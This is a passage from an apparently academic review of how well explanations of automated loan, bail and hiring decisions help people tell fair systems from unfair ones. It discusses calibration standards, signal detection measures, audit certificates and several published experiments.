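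Anyone who runs the experiment now should change how it selects applicants. The plan was to draw them separately from each system's refusals. If the unfair system decided by gender alone, everyone it refused would be a woman, and many of these women would have excellent records. The fair system would refuse both men and women. If the scenarios included the applicants' details, participants could notice the unfair pattern from those details alone, without the explanation. The control group would not correct for this, because it doesn't read about specific applicants. A simple remedy is to use only applicants whom both systems refuse.

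### Three versions of the standard

Schoeffer and Kuehl state their standard in three ways, which are not equivalent:

- **Change condition:** an explanation raises perceived fairness if and only if the system is fair.
- **Level condition:** perceived fairness is high when the system is fair and low when it is unfair.
- **Gap condition:** people who see the explanation rate the fair system significantly higher than the unfair one.

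"Calibrated" here means meeting the level condition, which is their definition of appropriate fairness perceptions. They test for it with the gap condition. Calibrated ratings must differ, since they are high for one system and low for the other, but ratings can also differ without being calibrated.

The invented ratings below show how one condition can be met without another. They are on a 7-point scale, and "high" and "low" mean above and below the midpoint of 4.

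| Explanation | Fair system | Unfair system | Average | Rating gap | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.2 | – |
| A (empty) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0.2 | None |
| B | 5.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 | Change, level, gap |
| C | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.8 | Change, gap |
| D | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Level, gap |

Explanation B is the best by any of the three conditions. A company that looked only at average ratings would choose explanation A, which has the highest. But A adds 0.6 to the ratings of both systems and leaves the gap between them at 0.2, so people who read it are no better at telling the systems apart than people who read no explanation.

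C moves both ratings in the right direction, but its readers still rate the unfair lender as more fair than unfair. D's readers end up with the right opinion of each lender, but D fails the change condition because it lowers the fair lender's rating from 5.4 to 5.0.

A woman whose lender discriminates would be much better off with D than with C. The change condition favours C only because people rated the fair lender 5.4 before they knew anything about it. They rated the unfair lender nearly as high, so the 5.4 had little basis, and replacing it with an informed 5.0 does no obvious harm. The change condition is therefore a poor definition of calibration, although a fair lender would care about it because it would lose some goodwill under D.

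The level condition has a different weakness because its threshold for a "high" rating, 4, is arbitrary. In Henning and Langenbach's study, readers rated automated refusals below the midpoint even when the letter gave specific reasons, so an experiment that used only refusals might find that no explanation led people to rate a fair system highly.

Research on trust has the same difficulty. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that compares users' trust in an AI system with the system's trustworthiness. Every session in its logs began in "under-trust", before the first exchange, because the two measures did not match. Fairness and perceived fairness are just as hard to put on one scale. For example, if approval rates differ by ten percentage points, there is no correct fairness rating out of 7.

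The gap condition avoids this problem because it compares ratings only with other ratings, but it does not specify how high the ratings should be. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, make a similar point about "warranted trust", which is trust caused by a system's trustworthiness. Researchers can test for it by varying how trustworthy a system is, but finding that trust changes accordingly does not justify any specific level of trust.

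The gap condition also depends on sample size, because it requires a statistically significant difference. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, a study with about 900 people per system would have an 80% chance of finding A's gap of 0.2 significant, although the gap is no larger than it was without an explanation. A better measure subtracts that original gap:

improvement = rating gap with the explanation − rating gap without it

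The improvement is 0 for A, 2.6 for B, 0.6 for C and 1.8 for D.

Even this measure can hide differences between readers, because it uses averages. C's rating of 4.8 for the unfair system could mean that everyone had slight doubts, or that three-quarters of readers noticed nothing and gave 5.6 while a quarter recognised the discrimination and gave 2.4. In the second case, some of the readers who recognised it might complain and get the lender investigated. Researchers therefore need to know how many people judged each system correctly, as well as the average rating.

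### Telling systems apart and leaning towards "fair"

If researchers counted only how many people recognised a fair system as fair, an explanation that made everyone answer "fair" would get a perfect score. Psychologists use signal detection theory to deal with the same problem in tasks such as hearing a faint tone. A listener who always reports a tone never misses one, but has not shown any ability to hear it.

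To apply the theory, researchers can ask participants whether the system is fair, or count every rating above 4 as "fair". They then calculate a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share calling the fair system fair) − z(share calling the unfair system fair)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

Suppose 90% of the people who read one explanation call the fair system fair, and 88% call the unfair system fair. Then d′ is 1.28 − 1.17, or about 0.11, so they can hardly tell the systems apart. For another explanation, the shares are 85% and 25%, and d′ is 1.04 − (−0.67), or about 1.71. Readers of the first explanation are slightly more likely to recognise the fair system, but only because they call almost everything fair.

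The measure works because a general leaning cancels out. Assume that each reader forms an impression of the system's fairness, and that impressions of both systems follow bell curves with the same spread. In units of that spread, let the average impression be F for the fair system and U for the unfair one, and let readers answer "fair" when their impression is above a cutoff c. Then:

z(share calling the fair system fair) = F − c

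z(share calling the unfair system fair) = U − c

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes c and leaves d′ = F − U. If a polite letter makes people more willing to call any lender fair, c falls and both shares rise, but d′ stays the same. d′ also stays the same if the letter improves the average impression of both lenders equally.

The average of the two z values measures the leaning. It is positive if people lean towards "fair" and negative if they lean towards "unfair".

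| Call the fair system fair | Call the unfair system fair | d′ | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 0.11 | 1.23 |
| 85% | 25% | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 47% | 1.72 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 7% | 1.73 | −0.61 |

In the last three rows, readers distinguish the systems about equally well but make different mistakes. With shares of 95% and 47%, nearly half would accept the unfair lender. With shares of 60% and 7%, few would accept it, but 40% would wrongly object to the fair one. Choosing between these explanations requires deciding which mistake is worse, which d′ does not measure.

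The two numbers can be combined into a version of the level condition. Most people judge both systems correctly when the absolute value of the leaning is less than half of d′. The last three rows meet this condition, and the first falls far short of it.

When each person judges only one system, d′ describes the group, so researchers can't use it to tell which individuals are good judges. It is also uncertain in small samples. With 100 people per system, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.36 to 0.57 for the first row and from 1.31 to 2.11 for the second. If everyone calls a system fair, z is infinite, so researchers usually adjust shares of 0% or 100% slightly.

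### Calibrated trust

Researchers asked a similar question about trust long before they asked it about fairness. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted their autopilot too much and failed to take control while it crashed their Airbus A320. It also describes paper-mill operators who trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, even though the controllers could have helped.

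Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They distinguish calibration from *resolution*, which is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Resolution is poor if a large difference in capability changes trust only slightly. The level condition corresponds to calibration in their sense, while the rating gap and d′ are closer to resolution.

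They also discuss *functional specificity*, which is high when people's trust reflects what each of a machine's functions can do. Perceptions of fairness can be specific in the same way. If a lender treated men and women alike but penalised older applicants, a well-informed applicant would approve of how it handled gender and object to how it handled age. Researchers cannot record both opinions with a single question about overall fairness.

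Calibrated trust does not guarantee calibrated fairness perceptions, because someone can trust a lender's predictions and still think its system unfair. Calibrated trust is also easier to achieve. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) emphasises that calibration depends on learning over repeated interactions, and a pilot can watch an autopilot over many flights, whereas a loan applicant may see only one decision. The paper also observes that much research still measures trust by overall ratings, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability. The same criticism applies to studies that report only whether an explanation raised perceived fairness.

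### Appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers who use AI, describes appropriate reliance as accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. Researchers can measure it by how often people do each. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust in largely the same way, even though the concepts differ.

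Appropriate reliance is a standard for decision-makers, such as a loan officer who can accept or override a recommendation. A refused applicant has no recommendation to rely on, and their closest comparable choice is whether to contest the refusal. That choice doesn't necessarily follow perceived fairness either, since John-Mathews found that one explanation reduced criticism of a sexist decision without making people rate it as fairer.

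Reliance research has its own version of the difference between d′ and leaning. Schöffer separates the *quantity* of reliance, which is how often people follow a system, from its *quality*, which is how well they distinguish its correct recommendations from its wrong ones. Suppose a system's yes-or-no recommendations are right 80% of the time, and a loan officer accepts 60% of them at random and reverses the rest. She will be right 56% of the time:

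0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

If an explanation persuades her to accept 90% of them, still at random, she will be right 74% of the time:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

She has become more accurate but no better at spotting mistakes. Similarly, if most lenders were fair, an explanation that made people call every lender fair would increase the share of correct judgments without helping anyone recognise an unfair one.

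*On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022) suggested that miscalibrated perceptions could lead decision-makers to accept wrong recommendations or override correct ones. But calibrated perceptions would not be enough to prevent this, because a fair system still makes mistakes and an unfair one is often right. A loan officer who correctly judges how fair a system is overall may still not know which of its recommendations to override. In the experiment in Schöffer's dissertation, people who thought a system was less fair overrode more of its recommendations, both correct and incorrect.

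### Calibrated probabilities

In statistics, calibration is a property of probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Someone judging lenders would be calibrated in this sense if 70% of the lenders they considered 70% likely to be fair were in fact fair.

This standard is much weaker than the level condition, because a person can meet it without being able to tell fair lenders from unfair ones. If half of all lenders are fair, a person who gives every lender a 50% chance of being fair is perfectly calibrated. The qualified applicants who applied Bayes' rule to their own results were also calibrated in the statistical sense, although their average estimates for the fair and the unfair lender were not far apart.

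Ordinary fairness ratings cannot meet the statistical standard, because a rating of 5.9 out of 7 is not a probability. To apply that standard, researchers would have to ask people how likely the system is to be fair.

Calibration is also the name of a formal fairness criterion. Schöffer recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US judges have used to assess how likely defendants are to reoffend. When journalists accused it of racial bias, its maker replied that it was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. This kind of calibration is a property of the scores and doesn't determine whether people's opinions of the program are right.

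### What a sound test needs

To test whether fairness perceptions are calibrated, researchers need a fair and an unfair system, a definition of fairness that participants accept, and the same applicants under both systems. They also need three controls.

The first is a group that receives no explanation. Its members should see everything else the other participants see, including the applicant's details, so that only the explanation differs. Without this group, researchers cannot tell whether an explanation created the rating gap or people would have noticed the unfairness without it.

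A second control group should receive a placebic explanation, such as "We assess every application under our lending criteria." The wording must be the same for both systems, so that it gives no clue about which is fair. This group shows how much people's ratings rise just because the lender has given a reason.

Suppose that explanation A in the table of ratings is placebic. Compared with no explanation, B raises the fair system's rating by 0.5, but A raises it by 0.6, so B's whole effect on that rating could come from having the form of an explanation. Compared with A, B lowers the fair system's rating by 0.1 and the unfair system's by 2.7, so B no longer meets the change condition. But B's rating gap is 2.6 points larger than the gap with either A or no explanation, so the measured improvement in the gap is the same with either control.

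The third control is the outcome. Schoeffer and Kuehl planned to show only refusals, which keeps the outcome constant but leaves out everyone the lender approves. Researchers should include both approvals and refusals under each system and compare the systems separately for each outcome, so that neither is rated fairer just because it approves more people.

Separate comparisons could also show that an explanation works only for some people. For example, people given the explanation might rate the fair system 4.9 and the unfair one 2.9 after a refusal, but 6.1 and 5.7 after an approval. The gap would be 2.0 after a refusal and 0.4 after an approval, so people would mostly notice unfairness when it might have hurt the applicant.

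An unfair system that approves every man and refuses every woman is unsuitable for this comparison, because researchers could not separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of the applicant's gender. A system that penalises women without refusing them all would produce both approvals and refusals for each sex.

Researchers should also decide in advance to rely mainly on ratings of distributive and procedural fairness, because even a lender that openly admitted to discriminating could deserve a high rating for informational fairness.

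Most of these experiments would ask people to judge decisions about somebody else. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes an alternative in which researchers varied how fairly a model treated the participants' own groups. This had mixed effects on perceived fairness.

Testing all four kinds of explanation, with both control groups, would require six explanation conditions, two systems and two outcomes, or 24 groups. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, researchers would need about 2,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting that an explanation widens the rating gap by 0.6 more than a placebic one does. To detect that difference separately after refusals and after approvals, they would need about 4,800 people, slightly more than took part in Henning and Langenbach's experiment.

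## Whether explanations help people tell fair systems from unfair ones

No published experiment appears to meet all of these requirements, but several have varied how fair a system was or recorded what people did after a warning that it might be biased. Their results depend on the kind of unfairness, because a truthful explanation of one decision can reveal some kinds but not others.

### What a truthful explanation can reveal

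Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans. Men and women are equally likely to repay, and the chance of repayment is the same in every postcode. A lender refuses everyone from one postcode, where 60 of the women and 20 of the men live, and approves everyone else. It therefore approves 40% of the women and 80% of the men.

Lender X fails both demographic parity and equality of opportunity. If 90% of applicants would repay, it approves 36 of the 90 women who would repay and 72 of the 90 men who would. But its system never uses gender. The table shows what the lender could truthfully tell a woman from postcode X.

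| Kind of explanation | What Lender X could truthfully tell her |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Your postcode counted against you (−−−). Your gender made no difference. |
| Sensitivity | We would have approved the loan if you had lived in another postcode. We would have refused a man with the same record. |
| Case-based | An earlier applicant much like you also lived in postcode X. We refused his loan too. |

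Unlike the deliberately misleading explanations in the bail experiment, which hid part of how the system worked, these explanations hide nothing. The missing fact is where women live, which is not part of the system.

Suppose Lender Z refuses everyone from postcode Z, where 40 of the women and 40 of the men live. It approves 60% of each group, and its letters match Lender X's except for the name of the postcode. Someone who read a letter from each lender could not tell which treats women worse unless they already knew who lives in each postcode. Without that knowledge, d′ would be zero however carefully people read. They might well object to any lender that judges people by postcode, but they would object to both lenders equally.

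Real systems can also treat men and women differently without using gender explicitly. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe research on systems that predict people's occupations from online biographies. These systems misclassified women surgeons significantly more often than men surgeons, and such disparities persisted even when the systems did not use pronouns or other explicit signs of gender.

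Explanations of single decisions are better at helping people tell fair systems from unfair ones when a system uses gender or race directly. If a different gender would have changed the decision, an honest sensitivity explanation can show that.

### Experiments that varied the system's fairness

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested a system that used race directly. They trained two versions of a program to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. One learned from the raw COMPAS records and treated being African American as a sign of higher risk. The other learned from records the researchers had adjusted to reduce this bias. The adjustment changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036, where 0 means no effect. Both versions were right about 67% of the time.

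The researchers recruited 160 American workers on Mechanical Turk and divided them among eight groups. Each group saw one version of the program and one of the four kinds of explanation that Binns and colleagues had described. For each of six defendants, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the program had made its prediction. Two of the defendants were borderline cases, for whom the raw version would have made the opposite prediction if their race had been different.

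Participants rated the adjusted version as fairer than the raw one (p = 0.03), so the four kinds of explanation, taken together, met the gap condition. But every group saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap the explanations caused.

Participants also gave much lower ratings to predictions about the borderline defendants (p < 0.001). This difference tended to be larger with sensitivity and case-based explanations, which concerned one defendant, than with input influence and demographic explanations, which described the whole system. The overall effect of explanation type was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), but sensitivity explanations differed significantly from input influence explanations. This makes sense because a sensitivity explanation could state that the program would have made the opposite prediction about a defendant of another race. One participant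 who read such a statement called it "racial profiling".

Part of the difference may come from objections to weak predictions rather than from race, since the raw version was on average only 52% confident about the borderline defendants. The case-based explanations made this weakness especially obvious. One participant complained that the program had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. For 16% of the defendants in the test data, the prediction contradicted the outcomes of most of the identical people in the records. Such explanations can lower a fair program's ratings as easily as an unfair one's.

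Dodge and colleagues suggest using explanations of the whole system to evaluate the model and explanations of single cases to examine individual predictions. Their evidence is better for the second suggestion. Explanations of the whole system mainly raised the ratings given by people who already trusted machine learning, which does not show that those people became better at recognising a biased model.

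Participants' prior views on using race to predict crime also mattered. About a third thought it was fair or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the raw version as less fair than the adjusted one. They may have understood the explanations and seen nothing to object to.

In a much smaller experiment, 25 university students each considered 18 decisions about health insurance prices and medical treatment. Some decisions came with an explicit statement of bias, for example that men paid €30 more than women with similar profiles. Others came with a statement that the system treated similar men and women alike, or with no information about fairness. The students also saw the importance of each feature, examples of similar and contrasting cases, or no explanation. They rated their trust in the system and how far they agreed that it treated women and men fairly.

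Telling the students that the system was biased lowered both their trust in it and its perceived fairness. But feature-importance explanations raised both ratings even when the students knew about the bias. Example-based explanations had no significant effect on either rating of the biased system. When the students knew that the system was fair, neither kind of explanation significantly raised its perceived fairness.

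With 25 students, the experiment gives only tentative evidence that feature importance explanations raised the perceived fairness of a system that people knew to be unfair. These explanations did not improve opinions of the fair system, so at face value their effect was the opposite of calibration. However, a direct test found no significant evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the system was biased, and the students rated the biased system as less fair than the fair one with either kind of explanation.

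*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* provides more recent evidence for the same worry. Participants made predictions about eight candidates with the help of a discriminatory model and agreed with it 74% of the time. They then rated their agreement that the model was fair across races on a scale from 1 to 7, with averages of 3.9 in one group and 4.8 in each of the other two. The two groups with the most explanatory information had the highest share of people who considered the model fair. One participant wrote that it had "no racial or gender bias".

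Those participants judged only an unfair model. More information seems to have made them worse at recognising that it was unfair, but the same information might have raised a fair model's ratings even more. The gap between the two models' ratings would then have widened, although most participants would still have been wrong about the unfair model.

*When to Explain?* (2024) included both a biased and an unbiased AI system, and tested whether the timing of explanations matters. Among its 303 participants, explanations before use seemed most valuable when the system was biased, and explanations afterwards when it was not. Designers can only act on this finding if they know whether their system is biased. Giving explanations at both times tended to raise "perceived trust calibration" whether or not the system was biased. This is people's own impression of how well their trust matches the system,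 and it can be badly mistaken.

The advice about timing would also be hard to apply to loans. Refused applicants normally get an explanation after the decision, so a lender that wanted to give one earlier would have to describe its system before people applied.

### What people do with their judgments

People who think an AI system is unfair can override it, which is useful if they mainly override its mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether explanations lead people to do this. They asked 600 people to decide whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers, and paid a small bonus for each correct answer. An AI system recommended an answer for each biography. It got eight right and six wrong, and its mistakes all followed gender stereotypes. It mistook three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors.

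One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw highlighted words that had influenced the system. One of these groups saw words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other saw words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife". The explanations were truthful because the researchers had trained two models on different vocabularies. They then chose biographies for which both models gave the same recommendation.

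| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Correct answers | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |

The two models made the same mistakes about the same people, yet their fairness ratings differed by about one point. If fairness depends on outcomes, this gap is an error. Participants could reply that they were judging the procedure, and that guessing someone's job from the word "husband" is a bad procedure whatever the result. The ratings partly reflect that view by design, since one of the three questions asked whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words. But the participants who saw job-related words thought fairly well of a model even though all its mistakes followed gender stereotypes. Lender X's applicants would be in much the same position.

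People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. But they overrode correct and incorrect recommendations alike, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

The explanations did change how the mistakes were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants wrongly classified 41% of the women professors as teachers, but only 22% of the men professors. Highlighting gendered words roughly halved this gap, from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7, while highlighting job-related words widened it. When gendered words were highlighted, participants wrongly classified fewer women professors and more men professors as teachers, because they were more reluctant to accept stereotypical recommendations, whether correct or not. This made the results more equal because the system's mistakes were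 stereotypical. If the system had mostly mistaken men professors for teachers, the same reluctance could have made the results less equal.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried warning people directly about bias. They asked 48 Americans, half African American and half Caucasian, to decide whether to grant parole to candidates described in short profiles. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was, which racial group it disadvantaged and how much each feature contributed.

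The researchers generated the bias shown in the charts at random, with equal numbers of high-bias and low-bias charts, and made the recommendations correct half the time for every group. Participants could not have learned from a chart how the AI actually treated people, so the study tests how participants behave after a warning, not whether their perceptions are calibrated.

Daish and colleagues measured bias as the gap between each participant's parole denial rates for African American and Caucasian candidates, ignoring which group was denied more often. The average gap fell from 27.1 percentage points when participants decided alone to 18.8 with the AI and 14.4 with the charts. They found a similar fall for men and women, and concluded that the charts had made people's decisions significantly fairer than decisions made alone.

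There is a simpler explanation. The number of decisions doubled at each step, and a difference based on only a few decisions is usually larger by chance. Someone who tossed a fair coin for every candidate would have no bias, but might easily deny parole to three of four candidates in one group and one of four in the other. If there are m candidates in each group, the average size of the difference for a coin-tosser is:

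expected difference = C(2m, m) / 4^m

Here C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. The table compares the formula with the results, in percentage points.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in each group (m) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Observed difference by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Observed difference by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Expected difference from coin tosses | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

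The observed differences by race are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but this calculation suggests that the unequal numbers could account for the whole improvement. To find out whether the charts work, researchers would need to give people the same number of decisions in each condition.

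The other results give little evidence that people used the charts. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the AI's recommendations without charts and 56.6% with them, not a significant difference, and overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Comparing high-bias with low-bias charts would have been more informative, but the paper reports results only for all the charts together. The charts were also hard to read. Even after an introductory video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They rated the system as less usable with the charts than without them.

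### Comparing several explanations

People may judge explanations more critically when they can compare them. Binns and colleagues tested this in two online experiments. In one, 325 people read 12 cases, and each person saw only one kind of explanation or none. The kind of explanation made little difference to most of their ratings. In the other, 65 people read about applicants turned down by four lenders or insurers, each of which gave a different kind of explanation. The kind of explanation then affected ratings of the process and of the factors used, for both loans and insurance. Case-based explanations were rated worst, especially compared with sensitivity explanations.

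Binns and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see one kind of explanation get used to it and focus on the details of the case, while people who see several kinds side by side notice the differences between them more.

The researchers did not vary how fair the lenders were, so the ratings show only which explanations people preferred. These preferences could even make calibration worse. If a fair lender sends case-based explanations and an unfair one sends sensitivity explanations, an applicant who compares them may prefer the unfair lender.

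Requiring each lender to provide several kinds of explanation would be safer. Dodge and colleagues recommend something similar, combining an overview of the model with explanations of individual cases. This would help if one kind revealed a use of race or gender that another left out, but not for Lender X's applicants, because the explanations in their letters all lead back to the postcode.

### Reporting results for groups

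The woman from postcode X also needs to be told, "We approve 40% of women and 80% of men." Demographic explanations can include this comparison, but they often don't. In the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, these explanations gave the percentage of past defendants in each group who had reoffended, for instance 40% of Caucasians and 55% of African Americans. Those figures describe the records the program learned from, not its predictions, and a reader could easily think they justify treating the groups differently.

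Some evidence suggests that people respond to a plain comparison. The students lowered their ratings after learning that men paid €30 more. The workers in Wang and colleagues' experiment did the same after seeing unequal error rates, as did people in the study by Lee, Jain and colleagues when explanations exposed an uneven distribution. If the distribution really is unfair, calibration requires a lower rating, though anyone who wants explanations to raise ratings would count that as a failure.

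But an uneven distribution is not always unfair. The lender in the earlier example that approved 45% of men and 30% of women satisfied equality of opportunity. If it published only its approval rates, many readers would probably judge it more harshly than that standard warrants. Lender X does deserve their disapproval, because its male and female applicants are equally likely to repay. To tell the two lenders apart, readers would also need to know how likely each group is to repay, and lenders rarely have the records to show this.

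Showing people a system's results for each group can also keep them from judging a fair system unfair. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people became more accepting of a model's use of sensitive features once they learned that this equalised error rates between groups. If a lender used gender to correct an existing bias, an explanation of how much each input influenced its decisions would make it look discriminatory, but its results for men and women could show that it was not. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling decision-makers about a system's fairness properties instead of leaving them to infer fairness from the features it uses.

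### Audit certificates

With a certificate, applicants don't have to interpret statistics. In the 2024 hiring experiment by Shulner-Tal and colleagues, certificates raised the perceived fairness of the AI system. But no experiment seems to have tested whether certificates help people tell fair systems from unfair ones, by giving people a certificate for a fair system and an honest report of failure for an unfair one.

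How much a certificate should change an applicant's mind depends on the auditors. Suppose an applicant sees a 50% chance that a lender is unfair, and that strict auditors certify 95% of fair lenders and 10% of unfair ones. After seeing a certificate, the applicant should think:

P(unfair | certified) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

If lax auditors certify 80% of unfair lenders as well as 95% of fair ones, the probability that a certified lender is fair is about 0.46, so the certificate provides almost no information. A strict auditor's certificate could have identical wording. An applicant who trusted both equally would be roughly right about the strictly audited lender but far too confident about the other.

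A missing certificate can be more informative than a certificate. With the strict auditors, an applicant whose lender lacks one should raise their estimate of the probability that the lender is unfair from 50% to about 95%. But this inference is valid only if applicants know that every lender has been audited, and an unfair lender will not volunteer that it failed. Regulators would therefore have to require every lender to be audited and to publish the result.

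To catch Lender X, the auditors would also have to compare its results for men and women. If they only changed the gender on each application and checked whether the decision changed, they would certify the lender.

### Counterfactuals chosen as evidence

A lender that selects its own sensitivity explanations can leave out the revealing ones. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, proposes a principle for choosing them. He argues that explanations matter to people mainly as evidence of whether a past decision was fair, and that two kinds of statement provide this evidence:

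- **Positive evidence:** a change within the person's control would have led to a better decision.
- **Negative evidence:** a change to something irrelevant, such as the person's race or gender, would not have led to a better decision.

The principle comes from a version of liberal egalitarianism under which differences in treatment are fair only if they depend on things people could plausibly control. Positive evidence is stronger when the change would have been easier for the person to make. In Leben's example, an applicant would have got a loan by paying off $2,000 of debt. That is better evidence of fairness than if they had needed to pay off $5,000, and much better than if they had also needed to change careers.

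On this view, a lender does not have to rank the features it used, because a ranking does not show what would have changed the decision. It also does not have to advise people on how to succeed next time. Leben thinks a lender that has treated someone fairly owes them no further help, although advice would be kind.

If lenders had to make both statements truthfully, they would also be evidence of unfairness. A lender that counted gender against women would have to admit that it would have approved a man with the same record. Dodge and colleagues' results suggest that many readers would notice, because sensitivity explanations that mentioned race seemed to provoke the strongest objections. But a third of participants did not object to using race, so some readers would not care.

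Lender X could still pass, because it can truthfully say that changing the applicant's gender would have made no difference. It can also say that she could have got the loan by moving house, which is within her control, although moving costs so much that this is weak evidence of fairness.

Leben discusses the objection that nobody can change a person's race and leave everything else the same, because race is tied to so many other facts about a life. He replies that such tests really vary the features that best predict race. A similar, stricter test for gender would vary the applicant's postcode, and Lender X would fail it.

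The stricter test is difficult to apply because relevant features can also predict gender. If the men who apply earn more than the women, income predicts gender, but a lender has a good reason to consider it. Somebody therefore has to decide which features that predict gender are legitimate. Lender X has no legitimate reason to use postcodes, because people repay equally often in every postcode. An applicant cannot check repayment rates, but an auditor with good repayment records might be able to.

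Even a complete set of these statements would not satisfy everyone. Leben acknowledges that fairness to individuals can conflict with parity between groups. In 2019 the median wealth of white families in the United States was about $188,000, and that of Black families was $24,000. A lender that treated equally wealthy applicants alike would probably approve white applicants much more often. Someone who accepts wealth as a relevant qualification would see the lender's counterfactuals as good evidence of fairness, but someone who wants demographic parity would still call the lender unfair. Researchers testing these explanations will therefore need to ask participants which standard they accept, as Schoeffer and Kuehl planned to do.

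## The argument for calibration and the objections to it

Researchers who want explanations to make systems seem fairer seldom explain why that would be good. Deck and colleagues found this when they sorted the claims in 175 articles about explanations and fairness into seven types. One type of claim is that explanations inform people's judgments of fairness, and another is that they improve people's perceptions of it. An explanation that exposes discrimination informs people's judgments without improving their perceptions. One of the quoted articles says the aim of explaining individual decisions is to strengthen users' confidence that the system does not conflict with their values, which is a good aim only if there is no such conflict.

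Deck and colleagues conclude that calibrated perceptions may in many cases be a better goal than positive ones. This is not an independent endorsement, because Schoeffer and Kuehl, who proposed the goal, are two of the review's four authors. Their concern is that decision-makers may rely on unfair recommendations and that decision subjects may not notice unfair treatment. Spelled out, the argument is:

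1. People's perceptions of fairness guide whether they accept, contest or rely on decisions.
2. Those responses serve people only if the perceptions track fairness.
3. Maximising perceived fairness does not make perceptions track fairness.
4. So explanations should aim at calibrated perceptions.

The first premise is roughly right. People who feel fairly treated are more likely to accept a decision, and people who thought an AI system was unfair overrode more of its recommendations. But other factors also affect how people respond, since they sometimes criticise a decision less without thinking it any fairer. The third premise has the best support. Empty letters raised fairness ratings, and false explanations made law students trust a bail system that used race.

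The second premise is too strong, because people can benefit from a mistaken belief. Someone who thinks every lender is fair will never waste time on a hopeless appeal. Suppose an appeal takes $50 worth of an applicant's time. Appeals against a fair lender always fail, while one in five appeals against an unfair lender succeeds, and success is worth $1,000. An appeal then gains the applicant $150 on average against an unfair lender and loses $50 against a fair one. If people appeal whenever they think the lender is unfair, 1,000 refused applicants would gain or lose the following amounts in total.

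| What applicants think | Half have an unfair lender | One in 20 has an unfair lender |
|---|---|---|
| Every lender is fair | $0 | $0 |
| Every lender is unfair | $50,000 | −$40,000 |
| After a persuasive explanation, 90% call a fair lender fair and 88% call an unfair one fair | $6,500 | −$3,850 |
| After an informative explanation, 85% call a fair lender fair and 25% call an unfair one fair | $52,500 | −$1,500 |
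| Everyone judges correctly | $75,000 | $7,500 |

The informative explanation does better than the persuasive one in both columns, as the argument predicts. But when unfair lenders are rare, applicants would do slightly better to trust every lender than to act on the informative explanation, because many would mistakenly appeal against fair lenders. This would change if appeals were cheaper. At $25 per appeal, applicants who had read the informative explanation would gain $3,000 in the last column. The figures also exclude the benefit to other people when complaints lead a regulator to investigate.

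So the argument should rest on a weaker premise, that people's responses usually serve them better when their perceptions track fairness more closely. This is plausible wherever unfairness is fairly common or appeals are easy to make. The conclusion also needs qualifying, because published audits could calibrate people's perceptions too. Deck and colleagues regard explanations as one of many tools for dealing with unfairness.

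### No agreed standard

Researchers cannot say whether perceptions are calibrated without choosing a definition of fairness and deciding which systems meet it. Starke and colleagues cite a review by Verma and Rubin that covered more than 20 formal definitions, and note that these definitions are often incompatible.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. The table compares three rules that a lender with perfect foresight could follow. Under the second and third rules, the lender first approves the people who would repay, then approves people who would not until it reaches the number the rule requires.

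| Rule | Approved (A / B) | Approved among those who would repay (A / B) | Would repay among those approved (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 60 / 30 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
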